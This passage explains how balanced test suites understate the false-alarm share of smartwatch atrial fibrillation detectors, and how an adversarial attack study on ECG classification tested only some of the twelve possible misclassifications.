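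A test suite with equal numbers of recordings with and without atrial fibrillation (AF) also understates the share of alarms that will be false when most wearers are healthy. Suppose a watch detects every case of AF but also gives an AF alarm to 2% of healthy people. In a suite with 5,000 recordings of each kind, 100 of the 5,100 alarms are false, or 2%. Among 10,000 wearers of whom 1% have AF, 198 of the 298 alarms are false, or 66%.

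The errors needn't be evenly spread either. Han and colleagues let the attack move normal, other and noisy recordings to any wrong class but moved AF only to "normal", because that mistake could leave a patient untreated. This is sensible for studying a dangerous error, but it leaves two of the 12 possible confusions untested: AF to "other" and AF to "noise". A team that wants to cover all 12 should report the success rate for each separately, so that the many less harmful errors don't hide a high rate of missed AF.
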